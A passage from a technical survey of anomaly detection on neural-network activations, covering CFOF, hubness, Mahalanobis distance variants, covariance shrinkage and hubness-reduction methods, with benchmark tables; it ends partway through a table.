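Angiulli proposed the Concentration Free Outlier Factor (CFOF) to avoid these ties. Instead of fixing the length of the neighbour lists and counting how many include the query, CFOF fixes the count and finds how long the lists must be:

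$$\text{CFOF}(q) = \min\left\{ \frac{k'}{n} : N_{k'}(q) \ge \rho n \right\} .$$

With 10,000 reference points and $\rho = 1\%$, the neighbour lists have to grow until 100 of them include the query. If that takes lists of 300 points, the score is 0.03. The table compares the scores in the Gaussian example, using $k = 10$ for the kNN score and the k-occurrence. The CFOF values come from Angiulli's formula for very high dimensions. The last row shows the anomaly with a 5% larger spread.

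| Squared distance from the centre | kNN score | k-occurrence | CFOF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations below average | 86.8 | 89 | 0.001 |
| Average | 87.8 | 0.8 | 0.03 |
| 3 standard deviations above | 89.3 | almost 0 | 0.43 |
| 4.6 standard deviations above | 90.0 | almost 0 | 0.78 |

The k-occurrences in the table are expected values, but a detector uses actual counts, which are whole numbers. It therefore can't distinguish between the last two rows, and it would often get a count of zero for an average query too. CFOF scores for the same queries cover most of the range from 0 to 1.

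### Do concentrated scores detect less?

Angiulli proves that the kNN score and LOF concentrate as the dimension grows, while CFOF does not. Angiulli measures contrast differently from Radovanović and colleagues, which is why their results seem to conflict. Angiulli says a score concentrates if nearly all points get values within any chosen percentage of a typical value. Detection, however, requires the gap between anomalies and normal inputs to be large compared with the variation among normal inputs.

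One formula from Angiulli's proof shows that both can be right. For Gaussian data, a kNN score that exceeds the typical score by a fraction $\varepsilon$ belongs to a point whose squared distance from the centre is

$$\sqrt{2}\,\varepsilon(2+\varepsilon)\sqrt{d}$$

standard deviations above average. In 50 dimensions, a score 1% above the typical one corresponds to 0.2 standard deviations, which is unremarkable. In 4,096 dimensions, the same 1% corresponds to 1.8. The percentages shrink as the dimension grows, but each percentage point means more. This is why diffuse anomalies become easier to detect even while the scores concentrate.

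Angiulli's theorems also imply that CFOF has no advantage over the kNN score in ranking points from a single cluster with independent coordinates. In the high-dimensional limit, both scores rise with the squared distance from the centre, so they rank the points in the same order and have the same AUROC. CFOF's values are easier to interpret, but this doesn't matter when the detector's threshold is set on normal data.

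CFOF has an advantage when clusters differ in density, because it uses the ranks of distances rather than the distances themselves. Angiulli tested this in 10,000 dimensions on two clusters with equal numbers of points, one ten times as spread out as the other. The outliers were the 5% of points farthest from their cluster's centre, moved another 20% outwards. When points were ranked by average distance to their $k$ nearest neighbours, never more than half of the top-ranked points were outliers, because this method found only the outliers from the looser cluster. Averaged over many values of $k$, all of CFOF's top-ranked points were outliers, compared with 95% of LOF's. Because the outliers were chosen for their distance from their cluster's centre, the test favours any method that tracks distance from the nearest centre.

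CFOF can give high scores to normal points in small clusters, because a normal point needs at least $\rho n$ others in its own cluster to get a low score. In the example with 100 legal letters, $\rho = 1\%$ requires a letter to be in the neighbour lists of 100 reference points, which would have to be all the letters. A letter that was even slightly unusual would get a high score.

On real data, CFOF's lead depends on choosing a good $k$. Angiulli took ten standard datasets with between 7 and 179 coordinates, treated each class in turn as normal and added ten points from other classes as outliers.

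| Detector | AUROC with the best $k$ | AUROC averaged over $k$ |
|---|---|---|
| CFOF | 0.845 | 0.732 |
| LOF | 0.799 | 0.716 |
| Reverse-neighbour count | 0.784 | 0.717 |
| Average distance to $k$ neighbours | 0.763 | 0.733 |

(For CFOF, $k$ stands for $\rho n$.) Finding the best $k$ requires labelled anomalies, which the builder of an anomaly detector usually lacks. The average over $k$ is closer to what a builder could expect, and on that average CFOF ties with the simple distance score. Even with the best $k$, CFOF's lead over the other three detectors in the table is not statistically significant at the 5% level.

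### Repairs within the family

Several researchers have tried to repair nearest-neighbour detectors without abandoning neighbour distances.

The subspace method of Ghosal and colleagues changes how the classifier is trained. An ordinary classifier computes a class's score by multiplying each number in the activation by a weight and adding up all the products. The subspace method adds up only the largest products, chosen separately for each image and class. In the main CIFAR-100 experiment, it uses a quarter of the 342 products. At test time, the detector computes ordinary kNN distances with all 342 numbers in the activation.

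Ghosal and colleagues attribute the improvement to overcoming the curse of dimensionality. But their comparison of different ways to choose the quarter of features supports the other explanation, that the training reduces the influence of irrelevant features.

| Coordinates used for each class score in training | Anomalies missed |
|---|---|
| All | 47% |
| A random quarter | 42% |
| The quarter with the smallest products | 64% |
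| The quarter with the largest products | 31% |

Whether the detector got better or worse depended on which quarter of the coordinates it used. This suggests that the number of coordinates was not the main problem. If it were, any quarter should have helped about equally. The main experiments report no k-occurrences, so it is unclear whether the training also reduced hubness.

Liu and colleagues' feature bank enhancement changes only the reference set, not the queries. For each coordinate, it finds the mean and a band around it that contains a chosen share of the reference values, then moves any value outside the band to the nearest edge. The reasoning is that extreme reference values are farther from normal queries than from subtle anomalies, so they make those anomalies look normal.

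The method reduced the share of anomalies that the kNN detector missed from about 30% to 25% on photographs of plants and animals, which Liu and colleagues classify as the hardest kind of anomaly. Applied to NNGuide, it reduced the average share missed across all five anomaly collections from 28% to 25%.

Liu and colleagues do not mention hubness, but their method could affect it, because pulling in extreme values makes the reference points more equal in length. In the Gaussian example, if the most extreme 5% of values in each coordinate were moved to the edge of the band, a reference point two standard deviations more central than average would appear in about 78 neighbour lists instead of 89. This change is small, and the kNN score would still follow the distance from the centre, so the improvement on images probably comes from something the Gaussian example lacks, such as skewed features.

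Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović proposed a third repair, AntiHub², which works on k-occurrences directly. As Angiulli describes it, the method takes a weighted average of a point's own k-occurrence and the sum of its neighbours' k-occurrences. Two points that appear in no neighbour lists can then get different scores, because one's neighbours may appear in more lists than the other's.

AntiHub² scores vary more than the plain counts, but they don't always rank outliers better. On a dataset of gene activity measurements, the plain counts of the top 10% of outliers were nearly identical, while their AntiHub² scores varied by about half of the median score. But on the ten labelled datasets, AntiHub² had an AUROC of 0.761 with the best $k$, compared with 0.784 for the plain count. In the test with two clusters and displaced outliers, its AUROC averaged over $k$ fell from 0.94 in 10 dimensions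 to 0.74 in 10,000.

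## Mahalanobis distance and other fitted densities

A Mahalanobis detector doesn't look up neighbours, so hubs can't affect it directly, but distance concentration can. Its covariance matrix is also hard to estimate in thousands of dimensions.

### Computing the distance

The version by Lee and colleagues, with one mean per labelled class, takes four steps.

1. For each class $c$, average the activations of its reference inputs to get the class mean $\mu_c$.
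2. Subtract from every reference activation the mean of its own class, and compute one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ from all the differences together.
3. Invert $\Sigma$.
4. For a query $q$, compute the squared distance $(q-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (q-\mu_c)$ to each class mean and take the smallest.

The inverse is easier to picture along the principal components, which are directions at right angles to each other in which the data are uncorrelated. If $l_i$ is the query's distance from the mean along component $i$, and the eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the reference data along it, the squared distance is

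$$s_{\text{M}}(q)^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{l_i^2}{\lambda_i} .$$

For a normal query, each component contributes 1 on average, whether its variance is large or tiny.

With CIFAR-10 as the normal data and photographs of house numbers (the SVHN dataset) as anomalies, this basic version had an AUROC of 0.939 and caught 55% of the anomalies at a 5% false positive rate. Lee and colleagues raised the detection rate to 96% by changing each image slightly to lower its distance before scoring it, and by taking a weighted sum of the scores from several layers. Learning the weights requires examples of anomalies, real or artificial, and changing the input slightly is harder with text because tokens can't change by small amounts.

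Language model prompts seldom come with class labels. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (Kamoi and Kobayashi, 2020) fitted a single mean and covariance to all the classes together, which requires no labels, and got the same AUROC of 0.939 on the same two datasets.

But a detector with a single mean can miss an anomaly that lies between clusters. In the earlier example with equal clusters of recipes and code, the anomaly halfway between them has a squared distance of about 4,095 from the overall mean, compared with 4,096 for normal queries. The gap between the clusters inflates the variance along the line that joins them, so the anomaly's position on that line barely affects its distance. With one mean per cluster, the anomaly's squared distance is 6,596, which is 28 standard deviations above normal.

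The garbled prompt that hid this anomaly from the kNN detector would have little effect here. It would move the mean of its cluster by a hundredth of a unit and raise the estimated variance along the line from 1 to 1.25, and the anomaly would still stand out by 22 standard deviations. Contamination on a larger scale does make detection worse. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) tested four image classifiers using reference sets with and without the classes that served as anomalies. The better of the Mahalanobis and kNN scores had an AUROC between 0.25 and 0.78 when those classes were included, and between 0.81 and 1.00 when they were left out.

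### Normal inputs lie in a thin shell

In the Gaussian example, the distance of normal queries from the mean averages about $\sqrt{d} = 64$, with a standard deviation of 0.7. Nearly all normal queries therefore lie in a thin shell between 62 and 66 units from the mean.

The density is highest at the mean, about $10^{889}$ times as high as in the shell. No normal input is near the mean, however, because the region around it has so little volume compared with the shell. The region that normal inputs occupy is called the typical set, and in high dimensions it excludes the point of highest density. A detector that flags only large distances gives a query at the mean a score of zero, the most normal score possible. It also does not flag a query halfway between the mean and the shell, although that query's squared distance is 34 standard deviations below average.

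Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, found real cases of this in image classifiers. Black or single-colour images cause little activity in the network, so their activations are short vectors, and short vectors tend to get low Mahalanobis scores whether or not they are anomalous. On a set of 17 such artificial image types, meant to be easy to detect, the detector failed on 5 with one network, 10 with another and 14 with a third. (A failure means missing at least 10% of the images at a 5% false positive rate.)

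One remedy is to flag unusually low scores as well as unusually high ones. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2019 proposal by Nalisnick and others to test for typicality this way. A two-sided test would catch the query at the mean, but not the earlier query whose length is all in one coordinate.

### 500 reference vectors in 4,096 dimensions

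So far we have assumed that the true covariance matrix is known, but in practice a builder has to estimate it. Once their mean is subtracted, 500 vectors span at most 499 directions. The estimated variance in the other 3,597 directions is exactly zero, so the matrix has no inverse.

A common workaround is the pseudoinverse, which ignores the directions with zero variance and inverts the rest. In the Gaussian example, where the true variance is 1 in every direction, the 499 remaining variance estimates are all too high, ranging from about 3.5 to 15. Every one of the 500 reference vectors gets the same squared score, 498, while new normal queries average 69 with a standard deviation of 4.7. A detector whose threshold is set from the reference vectors' scores would almost never raise an alarm, because an anomaly would need nearly three times the normal spread to reach 498.

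Setting the threshold on fresh normal inputs solves that problem but does not restore the lost sensitivity. The table shows how many standard deviations two anomalies from the earlier sections add to the score.

| Covariance estimate from 500 vectors | 16.5-unit shift in an unknown direction | 5% larger spread |
|---|---|---|
| True covariance, for comparison | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| Pseudoinverse | 1.0 | 1.5 |
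| Top 50 principal components | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Shrinkage, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 2.8 | 4.4 |
| Diagonal | 3.0 | 4.6 |

Shrinkage mixes the estimate $S$ with a sphere of the same average variance:

$$\hat\Sigma = (1-\alpha)\, S + \alpha\, \frac{\operatorname{tr}(S)}{d}\, I .$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, the 3,597 missing directions get a variance of 0.1 instead of zero. This is a tenth of the true value, but it is the same for all of them, so their contributions to the score are in the right proportions to each other. The diagonal estimate, which Min and colleagues use, keeps the variance of each coordinate and sets all correlations to zero. It needs only 4,096 numbers instead of 8.4 million, and 500 vectors are enough to estimate each to within about 6%.

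The example favors both methods because its true covariance is spherical. A diagonal estimate ignores correlations, so it can't detect a query that violates one. If two coordinates have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.99, a query with values 2 and −2 has a true squared distance of 800, but the diagonal estimate gives 8.

With the pseudoinverse, adding reference vectors can make a shift harder to detect. By standard formulas for random covariance matrices, the 16.5-unit shift stands out by 1.5 standard deviations with 2,000 vectors, but by only 0.5 with 4,000. As the number of vectors approaches the number of dimensions, some estimated variances come close to zero, and dividing by them makes the score noisy. Even with 10,000 vectors, the smallest estimated variance is 0.13 when the true value is 1, which magnifies that direction about eightfold, and the shift stands out by 2.3 standard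 deviations instead of the ideal 3. With $n > d$ vectors, sensitivity is the ideal multiplied by $\sqrt{1 - d/n}$.

The same problem occurs with real activations. In *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023) fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small language model with 768-dimensional activations, to recognise what a chatbot's user wants. The anomalies were requests outside the chatbot's range. With 60 reference vectors, the AUROC was 0.85. When they kept the same network and re-estimated only the covariance, using 30,000 vectors, the AUROC rose to 0.99, so the activations already contained the necessary information. Most of the gain came from the first 400 vectors, which suggests that these activations vary in far fewer than 768 directions.

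A detector that needs that much labelled data is of little use for a new chatbot, so Talur and colleagues compared repairs that use only five examples per class.

| Dataset | Reference vectors | Pseudoinverse | Diagonal | Shrinkage, $\alpha = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD, 3 classes | 15 | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| SNIPS | 25 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| ROSTD, 12 classes | 60 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
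| CLINC150 | 750 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

Whether the covariance matrix was repaired mattered much more than how. The Ledoit–Wolf method, which computes $\alpha$ from the data, gave an AUROC within 0.001 of the fixed value's in all four cases. It chooses the $\alpha$ that minimises the expected squared error of the covariance matrix. This criterion isn't quite right for a detector, because errors in the smallest variances barely affect the matrix but dominate its inverse. Perhaps for this reason, *CLASP* (2026), a detector for models that process both images and text, applies Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage and then adds a small constant to every variance. *Mahalanobis PatchCore* (2026), on industrial inspection, also describes an optional minimum for the eigenvalues.

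### Which directions to keep

Truncation to the leading principal components did worst in the table because all directions in that example have equal variance, so the 50 it keeps are arbitrary. It does better when the data have a few strong directions. In an earlier example, 20 directions have a standard deviation of 1 and the other 4,076 have 0.1. The 20 stand out even with 500 reference vectors. A detector that uses only those 20 can detect a shift of 4.4 units along one of them, whereas the full Mahalanobis distance needs a shift of 16.5, even with the true covariance. But the truncated detector misses any anomaly confined to the other 4,076 directions.

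Researchers disagree about which principal components reveal anomalies. Kamoi and Kobayashi split the 512 components of an image classifier's activations into the first 9, which hold about 70% of the variance, and the rest. Using only the first 9 to detect the house numbers gave an AUROC of 0.881. Using the other 503 gave 0.941, slightly more than using all 512, although those 503 are nearly useless for telling the ten classes apart. Ren and colleagues, with CIFAR-100 as the normal data and CIFAR-10 as the anomalies, found instead that anomalies differed from normal images in the top 120 components and that the rest only added noise.

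The type of anomaly probably explains much of the difference. House numbers look nothing like CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles, so they change the activations in directions that normal images hardly use. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both show everyday things and differ mainly in the features that distinguish one class from another. Such anomalies, called near-OOD, are harder to detect.

Bolluyt and Comaniciu (2026), in *ReMaD*, drop far fewer components. They keep enough to hold 95% or 99% of the variance, and choose between the two by how quickly the eigenvalues fall off, without using any anomalies. They tested three image models on four normal datasets, with near and far anomalies separately. The truncated distance beat both the full Mahalanobis distance and the Euclidean distance in 22 of the 24 comparisons. This fits Kamoi and Kobayashi's result, because dropping the last few percent of the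 variance removes the worst-estimated directions but keeps most of the components after the ninth.

Shrinkage allows a gradual version of the same choice, since raising $\alpha$ moves the score from Mahalanobis towards Euclidean distance. *Decodable but Not Detectable* tested this on vectors that record how transformers respond to disturbances such as switching off attention heads. On average, 86% to 94% of the squared difference between normal inputs and anomalies lay in the 10% of directions with the most variance. Moving towards Euclidean distance raised the AUROC in most settings, by up to 0.08, but lowered it slightly in a few.

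### Relative Mahalanobis distance

Ren and colleagues remove the uninformative directions by subtraction. They fit a second Gaussian to the whole reference set, ignoring the classes, and subtract the squared distance to it:

$$s_{\text{rel}}(q) = \min_c \big[ s_c(q)^2 - s_0(q)^2 \big] ,$$

where $s_c$ is the distance to class $c$ and $s_0$ the distance to the second Gaussian. In a direction where the classes don't differ, both Gaussians have the same mean and variance, so their contributions cancel. What remains comes from the directions that separate the classes.

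In the example of recipes and code, moving a query 5 units from the recipes towards the code raises its ordinary squared distance by 25, or 0.3 standard deviations. The relative distance rises by about the same amount, but its standard deviation among normal queries is only 1.4, so the rise is about 18 standard deviations. However, the relative distance is much worse at detecting a 5% larger spread in every coordinate. The ordinary distance detects this change at 4.6 standard deviations, but the relative distance barely changes because the two distances it subtracts rise almost equally.

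Ren and colleagues tested near-OOD data of several kinds. The table gives the AUROC.

| Normal data and network | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, trained from scratch | 0.749 | 0.810 |
| Bacterial DNA, trained from scratch | 0.531 | 0.690 |
| CLINC150, BERT without fine-tuning | 0.755 | 0.920 |
| CLINC150, BERT after fine-tuning | 0.979 | 0.976 |

Fine-tuning BERT, an early transformer for text, on the chatbot requests removed the advantage, perhaps because training to separate the classes suppresses features that don't help with that. The subtraction helps most with general-purpose activations, which a detector on a language model usually reads. However, if the reference set forms a single class, the two Gaussians are identical and every query scores zero. A builder without labels would have to either sort the reference inputs into groups first or fit the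 second Gaussian to a broader collection of text.

### Mahalanobis++

Müller and Hein show that in many image classifiers, the lengths of activations vary far more, both within and between classes, than they would if the activations were Gaussian. They prove that the squared length of Gaussian activations would concentrate around $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma) + \lVert\mu\rVert^2$, so lengths would hardly vary within a class. Classes with longer activations also tend to have a larger spread, so one shared covariance matrix is too wide for some classes and too narrow for others.

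Mahalanobis++ divides every activation by its length before computing the means, the covariance and the distances. This reduced the failures on the 17 artificial image types to zero for all three networks. It also spread the false alarms more evenly across the 1,000 ImageNet classes. In one network, they came from 634 classes before the change and 728 after it.

Müller and Hein then compared detectors on 44 image classifiers, with ImageNet as the normal data and five collections of anomalies. The table gives the share of anomalies missed at a 5% false positive rate, averaged over all 44 classifiers and for three individual ones.

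| Network | kNN | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 44 | 48.9% | 42.5% | 34.9% |
| SwinV2-B, pretrained on a larger ImageNet | 40.0% | 41.6% | 26.7% |
| ResNet-50 with contrastive training | 47.0% | 95.5% | 44.5% |
| ViT-B/16 with heavy augmentation | 54.3% | 25.7% | 28.3% |

The kNN score, which also uses activations divided by their length, performed worse than Mahalanobis++ on all 44 networks. In a smaller comparison on CIFAR-100, it performed better on one of eight networks, by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Dividing by length made the Mahalanobis score worse on three of the 44 networks. Two of these were vision transformers whose activation lengths already varied about as little as the Gaussian model predicts.

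Mahalanobis++ divides each activation by its length before computing the Mahalanobis distance. Multiplying all activations by the same factor leaves that distance unchanged, so the division matters only where lengths differ. Nielsen and colleagues' hub counts suggested that last-layer activations in OPT and OLMo have nearly equal lengths. If so, Mahalanobis++ would make little difference to a detector that reads that layer, though it may matter more for other models or layers. The division also prevents the detector from catching anomalies that change only an activation's length.

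### Distances to every class, and several layers

Mahalanobis++ still uses only the distance to the nearest class mean. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, observe that a normal image is close to one class mean and far from all the others, while an anomaly tends to be moderately far from all of them. The squared distances to the class means therefore vary more for normal images. MahaVar subtracts this variance from the Mahalanobis++ score:

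$$s(q) = \min_c s_c(q)^2 - \alpha \operatorname{Var}_c\big[s_c(q)^2\big] .$$

Here $\alpha$ is the weight of the variance, not a shrinkage parameter. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the anomaly collections, and the ImageNet results are also averaged over three networks.

| Normal data | kNN | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | MahaVar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.918 | 0.881 | 0.908 | 0.911 |
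| CIFAR-100 | 0.784 | 0.669 | 0.828 | 0.838 |
| ImageNet | 0.834 | 0.802 | 0.878 | 0.886 |

Most of the improvement over the original method comes from dividing by length. The variance adds about 0.01 at most, and kNN is still ahead on CIFAR-10. Kim and Yoon chose $\alpha$ with a validation set that contained anomalies. On one network, raising $\alpha$ from 0.05 to 0.2 lowered the validation AUROC from 0.928 to 0.893. Like the relative distance, the method needs classes, because the variance of a single distance is zero.

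In *Don't Collapse Your Features*, Ray (2026) joins the activations of an early layer, which captures texture, to those of a late one, which captures content. Ray then divides the joined vector by its length and computes a single Mahalanobis distance, whereas Lee and colleagues add up one score per layer. A small network combines Ray's distance with two other measures of uncertainty. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, the average AUROC was 0.948, compared with 0.897 for kNN and 0.679 for the plain Mahalanobis distance.

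That comparison is uneven because the small network trains on house numbers and random noise, and the test anomalies include different examples of both. In a separate comparison, using both layers instead of only the late one raised the average AUROC from 0.927 to 0.937, a gain about as large as the standard deviation between training runs (0.009).

For plain Mahalanobis distance on CIFAR-10 against house numbers, Ray reports an AUROC of 0.607, while Lee and colleagues reported 0.939. Both used ResNet classifiers. The score evidently depends so much on how the network was trained that a ranking of detectors on one network is weak evidence of how they will rank on another.

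On RoBERTa, Mahalanobis distance and kNN perform about equally well. *Decodable but Not Detectable* used a collection of film reviews as the normal data and three other text collections as anomalies. Mahalanobis distance had AUROCs of 0.927, 0.898 and 0.940, while kNN had 0.924, 0.883 and 0.928. In a harder test, the anomalies were posts from a newsgroup about Mac hardware and the normal data were posts from other newsgroups. kNN did better on this test, with 0.571 against 0.514, but neither is much better than chance.

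### Mixtures, flows and autoencoders

A Gaussian mixture gives each cluster its own mean $\mu_j$, covariance $\Sigma_j$ and weight $\pi_j$, and scores a query by

$$s(q) = -\log \sum_j \pi_j\, \mathcal{N}(q \mid \mu_j, \Sigma_j) .$$

Here $\mathcal{N}$ is the Gaussian density. Separate covariances avoid the poor fit of a shared one, but at 4,096 dimensions each has 8.4 million parameters, which must be estimated from its own cluster's data alone. In Müller and Hein's comparison, a mixture detector missed 56.3% of anomalies on average, more than either kNN or the plain Mahalanobis distance.

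A normalizing flow can fit more complicated shapes. It is a neural network $f$ that transforms activations reversibly into vectors that follow a standard Gaussian. The density of a query is the Gaussian density of $f(q)$ times a factor for how much $f$ stretches space there:

$$\log p(q) = \log \mathcal{N}\big(f(q) \mid 0, I\big) + \log \left| \det \frac{\partial f}{\partial q} \right| .$$

Ren and colleagues tried a small normalizing flow on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 and got an AUROC of 0.761, compared with 0.749 for plain Gaussians. Subtracting the log-density of a second flow, fitted to all classes together, raised the AUROC to 0.783, still below the 0.810 of the relative Mahalanobis distance.

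A better density model doesn't necessarily make a better detector, because an anomaly can have a higher density than normal data even under the true distribution. The thin shell is one reason. Another is that density depends on the scale of measurement. If the logarithm of a quantity follows a standard normal distribution, the density of the logarithm peaks at 0, which corresponds to a value of 1, but the density of the quantity itself peaks at 0.37. A flow's stretching factor depends on the scale in the same way, and small differences add up over thousands of dimensions. Subtracting a second log-density cancels the effect, because a change of scale alters both by the same amount.

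An autoencoder compresses an activation to a short code and reconstructs it, without estimating a density. The score is the squared difference between the original and the reconstruction. If the autoencoder is linear, the best code is the leading principal components, so the score is the squared length of the part of the activation outside them. It uses exactly the directions that truncation discards. An anomaly along the leading components is reconstructed perfectly and scores zero, however far out it lies. ViM, a detector for image classifiers, compensates by combining the length outside the leading components with the classifier's outputs. In Müller and Hein's comparison, ViM missed 41.9% of anomalies on average, slightly fewer than the plain Mahalanobis distance did.

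## Hubness reduction and its use in a detector

Researchers have developed more than a dozen methods to reduce hubness, mainly to improve search and classification, which depend on finding the right neighbours in the right order. A detector, however, needs a score that rises as a query moves away from the reference set, and some of the most effective methods cancel that rise.

### Changing the vectors

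Centring subtracts the mean of the data from every vector. This changes inner products but not Euclidean distances, so centring alone does not affect a detector that uses those distances. A reference point's average inner product with a set of queries equals its inner product with the queries' mean. When that mean is zero, the average is zero for every reference point, so none is more similar to the queries on average than any other.

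Dividing each vector by its length removes the advantage that made central points hubs in the Gaussian example. All squared norms become 1, so

$$\lVert q - x \rVert^2 = 2 - 2\, q \cdot x ,$$

and a reference point $x$ can no longer gain from a small norm. The directions of centred Gaussian data are also evenly spread, so no hubs remain. Nielsen and Hansen (2023), in *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces*, simulated this at three different dimensions. At the highest, the division reduced the k-skewness from 11.6 to 0.4.

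Real data seldom have evenly spread directions. Salvy and colleagues measured how often the most popular 1% of points appear in neighbour lists, relative to the average point. This ratio is slightly above 2 when there is no hubness. Across a range of image and audio encoders, which are networks that turn a picture or a sound into a vector, it averaged 8.8 before dividing each vector by its length and 6.0 after.

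Nielsen and Hansen therefore transform the data first so that dividing each vector by its length works. For each coordinate, their method, f-norm, draws as many standard normal numbers as there are vectors. It replaces the coordinate's smallest value with the smallest draw, the second smallest with the second smallest draw, and so on. Then it divides each vector by its length. In simulated data with very skewed coordinates, f-norm reduced the k-skewness from 19.3 to 0.3.

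A detector that used f-norm would lose information about extreme values. With 10,000 vectors, the largest standard normal draw is about 3.9, so a coordinate 64 standard deviations from the mean would be mapped to about 3.9 at most. Nielsen and Hansen also transform the test vectors together with the training vectors, which would make a query's score depend on the other queries in its batch. A detector that scores queries one at a time would need a mapping fixed in advance from the reference set.

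A network can also learn vectors that have few hubs. In *Hubs and Hyperspheres* (2023), Trosten and others prove that points spread uniformly over a sphere have no hubs, and learn embeddings that balance an even spread against keeping similar points together. They designed the method for classifying images from a few labelled examples, with all the queries available at once. In a detector, spreading the queries evenly could move anomalies among the normal points.

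### Changing the distances

Most methods leave the vectors alone and rescale the distances. They exploit an asymmetry: a hub is a near neighbour of many points, but only $k$ points can be among the hub's own $k$ nearest. Local scaling treats two points as close only if the distance $d$ between them is small by the standards of both:

$$\text{LS}(q, x) = 1 - \exp\left(-\frac{d^2}{\sigma_q\, \sigma_x}\right) .$$

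Here $\sigma$ is a point's distance to its own $k$-th nearest neighbour. The non-iterative contextual dissimilarity measure (NICDM) uses the average distance to the $k$ nearest neighbours, $\mu$, which is less noisy:

$$\text{NICDM}(q, x) = \frac{d}{\sqrt{\mu_q\, \mu_x}} .$$

In the Gaussian example, the reference point that appears in 89 lists is on average about 86.6 units from its ten nearest neighbours, compared with 87.5 for a typical reference point. Dividing by the square root of this smaller average makes the hub look slightly farther from every query, which reduces the number of lists it appears in to about 50. Dividing by $\mu_x$ itself reduces the number to about 11, close to the average of 10.

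The iterative version, ICDM, repeats the NICDM step until all points have the same average neighbour distance. This gives each point one factor $\delta$, and the corrected distance between $x$ and $y$ is $d\,\delta_x \delta_y$. In tests by Salvy and colleagues, ten rounds brought every point's average to within 0.17% of the overall mean.

Cross-domain similarity local scaling (CSLS), which Lample and others introduced in 2018 for translating words, does much the same for cosine similarity:

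$$\text{CSLS}(q, x) = 2\cos(q, x) - r_q - r_x .$$

The penalty $r$ is a point's average cosine similarity to its $k$ nearest neighbours in the other collection, so a point that is similar to many others there gets a larger penalty.

Schnitzer, Flexer and colleagues (2012), in *Local and Global Scaling Reduce Hubs in Space*, proposed mutual proximity, which uses all the distances instead of only the shortest. It is the share of reference points that are farther than $d$ from both $q$ and $x$:

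$$\text{MP}(q, x) = \frac{1}{n}\,\big|\{\, j : d_{q,j} > d \ \text{ and } \ d_{x,j} > d \,\}\big| ,$$

and $1 - \text{MP}$ serves as the new distance. A hub is fairly close to everything, so fewer points are farther from it than the query is, and its mutual proximity falls. A faster version fits a bell curve to each point's distances and multiplies the two probabilities of a larger distance.

DisSimLocal comes from Hara and colleagues' work on flattening density gradients. It subtracts each point's squared distance from $c$, the mean of its own $k$ nearest neighbours:

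$$\text{DSL}(q, x) = \lVert q - x \rVert^2 - \lVert q - c_q \rVert^2 - \lVert x - c_x \rVert^2 .$$

### What the corrections cost

Feldbauer and Flexer (2018), in *A comprehensive empirical comparison of hubness reduction in high-dimensional spaces*, timed the methods on 10,000 simulated points with 10,000 coordinates each, using one processor core. In the table, $m$ is the number of coordinates. NICDM, local scaling and mutual proximity start from distances that have already been computed, so their times do not include the time in the first row.

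| Computation | Growth in cost | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distances | $n^2 m$ | 26 seconds |
| NICDM | $n^2$ | 3 seconds |
| Local scaling | $n^2$ | 4 seconds |
| Mutual proximity, bell curves | $n^2$ | 8 seconds |
| DisSimLocal, including distances | $n^2 m$ | 51 seconds |
| Mutual proximity, exact | $n^3$ | 23 minutes |

Most of the computation for hubness reduction happens once, when the builder prepares the reference set. An exact kNN detector already computes the query's distance to every reference point, and it can store each reference point's scale. Mutual proximity is harder to apply to new queries because, strictly speaking, each query becomes part of every other point's distance distribution. Schnitzer and colleagues point out that classifying a new point would therefore require the full distance matrix again. But with thousands of reference points, one more hardly changes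 any distribution, so a builder could compute the distributions once and reuse them.

Schnitzer and colleagues also estimated each bell curve from the distances to only 30 random points. Classification accuracy differed significantly from that of the exact method on just three of 30 datasets, but hubness fell less. The free software *scikit-hubness* (Feldbauer, Rattei and Flexer, 2019) implements mutual proximity, local scaling and DisSimLocal, including approximate versions whose computation grows in proportion to $n$.

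### Less hubness, and sometimes better neighbours

Schnitzer and colleagues reduced the average k-skewness of their 30 datasets from 2.5 to 0.94 with NICDM and to 0.29 with mutual proximity. Either method raised the share of mutual neighbour relations from 46% to about 70%. Both improved nearest-neighbour classification mainly on datasets whose k-skewness had been above 1.4. In the most extreme case, a collection of Twitter posts with a k-skewness of 14.6, accuracy rose from 27% to 53% with NICDM and to 51% with mutual proximity. The corrections made little difference where hubness was low, and none of the statistically significant changes in accuracy was a decrease.

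Part of the improvement came from the hubs themselves. In the nine datasets with the strongest hubness, 46% of the hubs' appearances in neighbour lists were in the lists of points with a different label. Either correction reduced this to about 35%.

Feldbauer and Flexer compared 12 methods on 50 datasets. DisSimLocal reduced hubness most, but it was not significantly better than mutual proximity, local scaling, NICDM and two shared-neighbour methods, which measure how much two points' neighbour lists overlap. Only local scaling, NICDM and mutual proximity classified significantly better than plain Euclidean distance. The shared-neighbour methods made classification worse. Flexer and Schnitzer had earlier tested shared neighbours on six datasets in *Can Shared Nearest Neighbors Reduce Hubness in High-Dimensional Spaces?*, and found that they reduced hubness in all six but improved accuracy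 in only three. A low k-skewness therefore doesn't prove that the neighbours have become more meaningful.

Salvy and colleagues measured hubness in vectors from trained neural networks, so their comparison is the closest to a detector's activations. They tested five encoders, with up to four datasets for each. Hubness was weakest for ImageNet photographs in DINOv2, where the top 1% of points appeared in neighbor lists 4.4 times as often as average and 10% of points appeared in none. It was strongest for photographs of bedrooms in VGG16, an older network, where the figures were 16.6 times and 31%.

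The next table gives their averages for each correction.

| Correction | Popularity of the top 1%, relative to average | Points in no lists |
|---|---|---|
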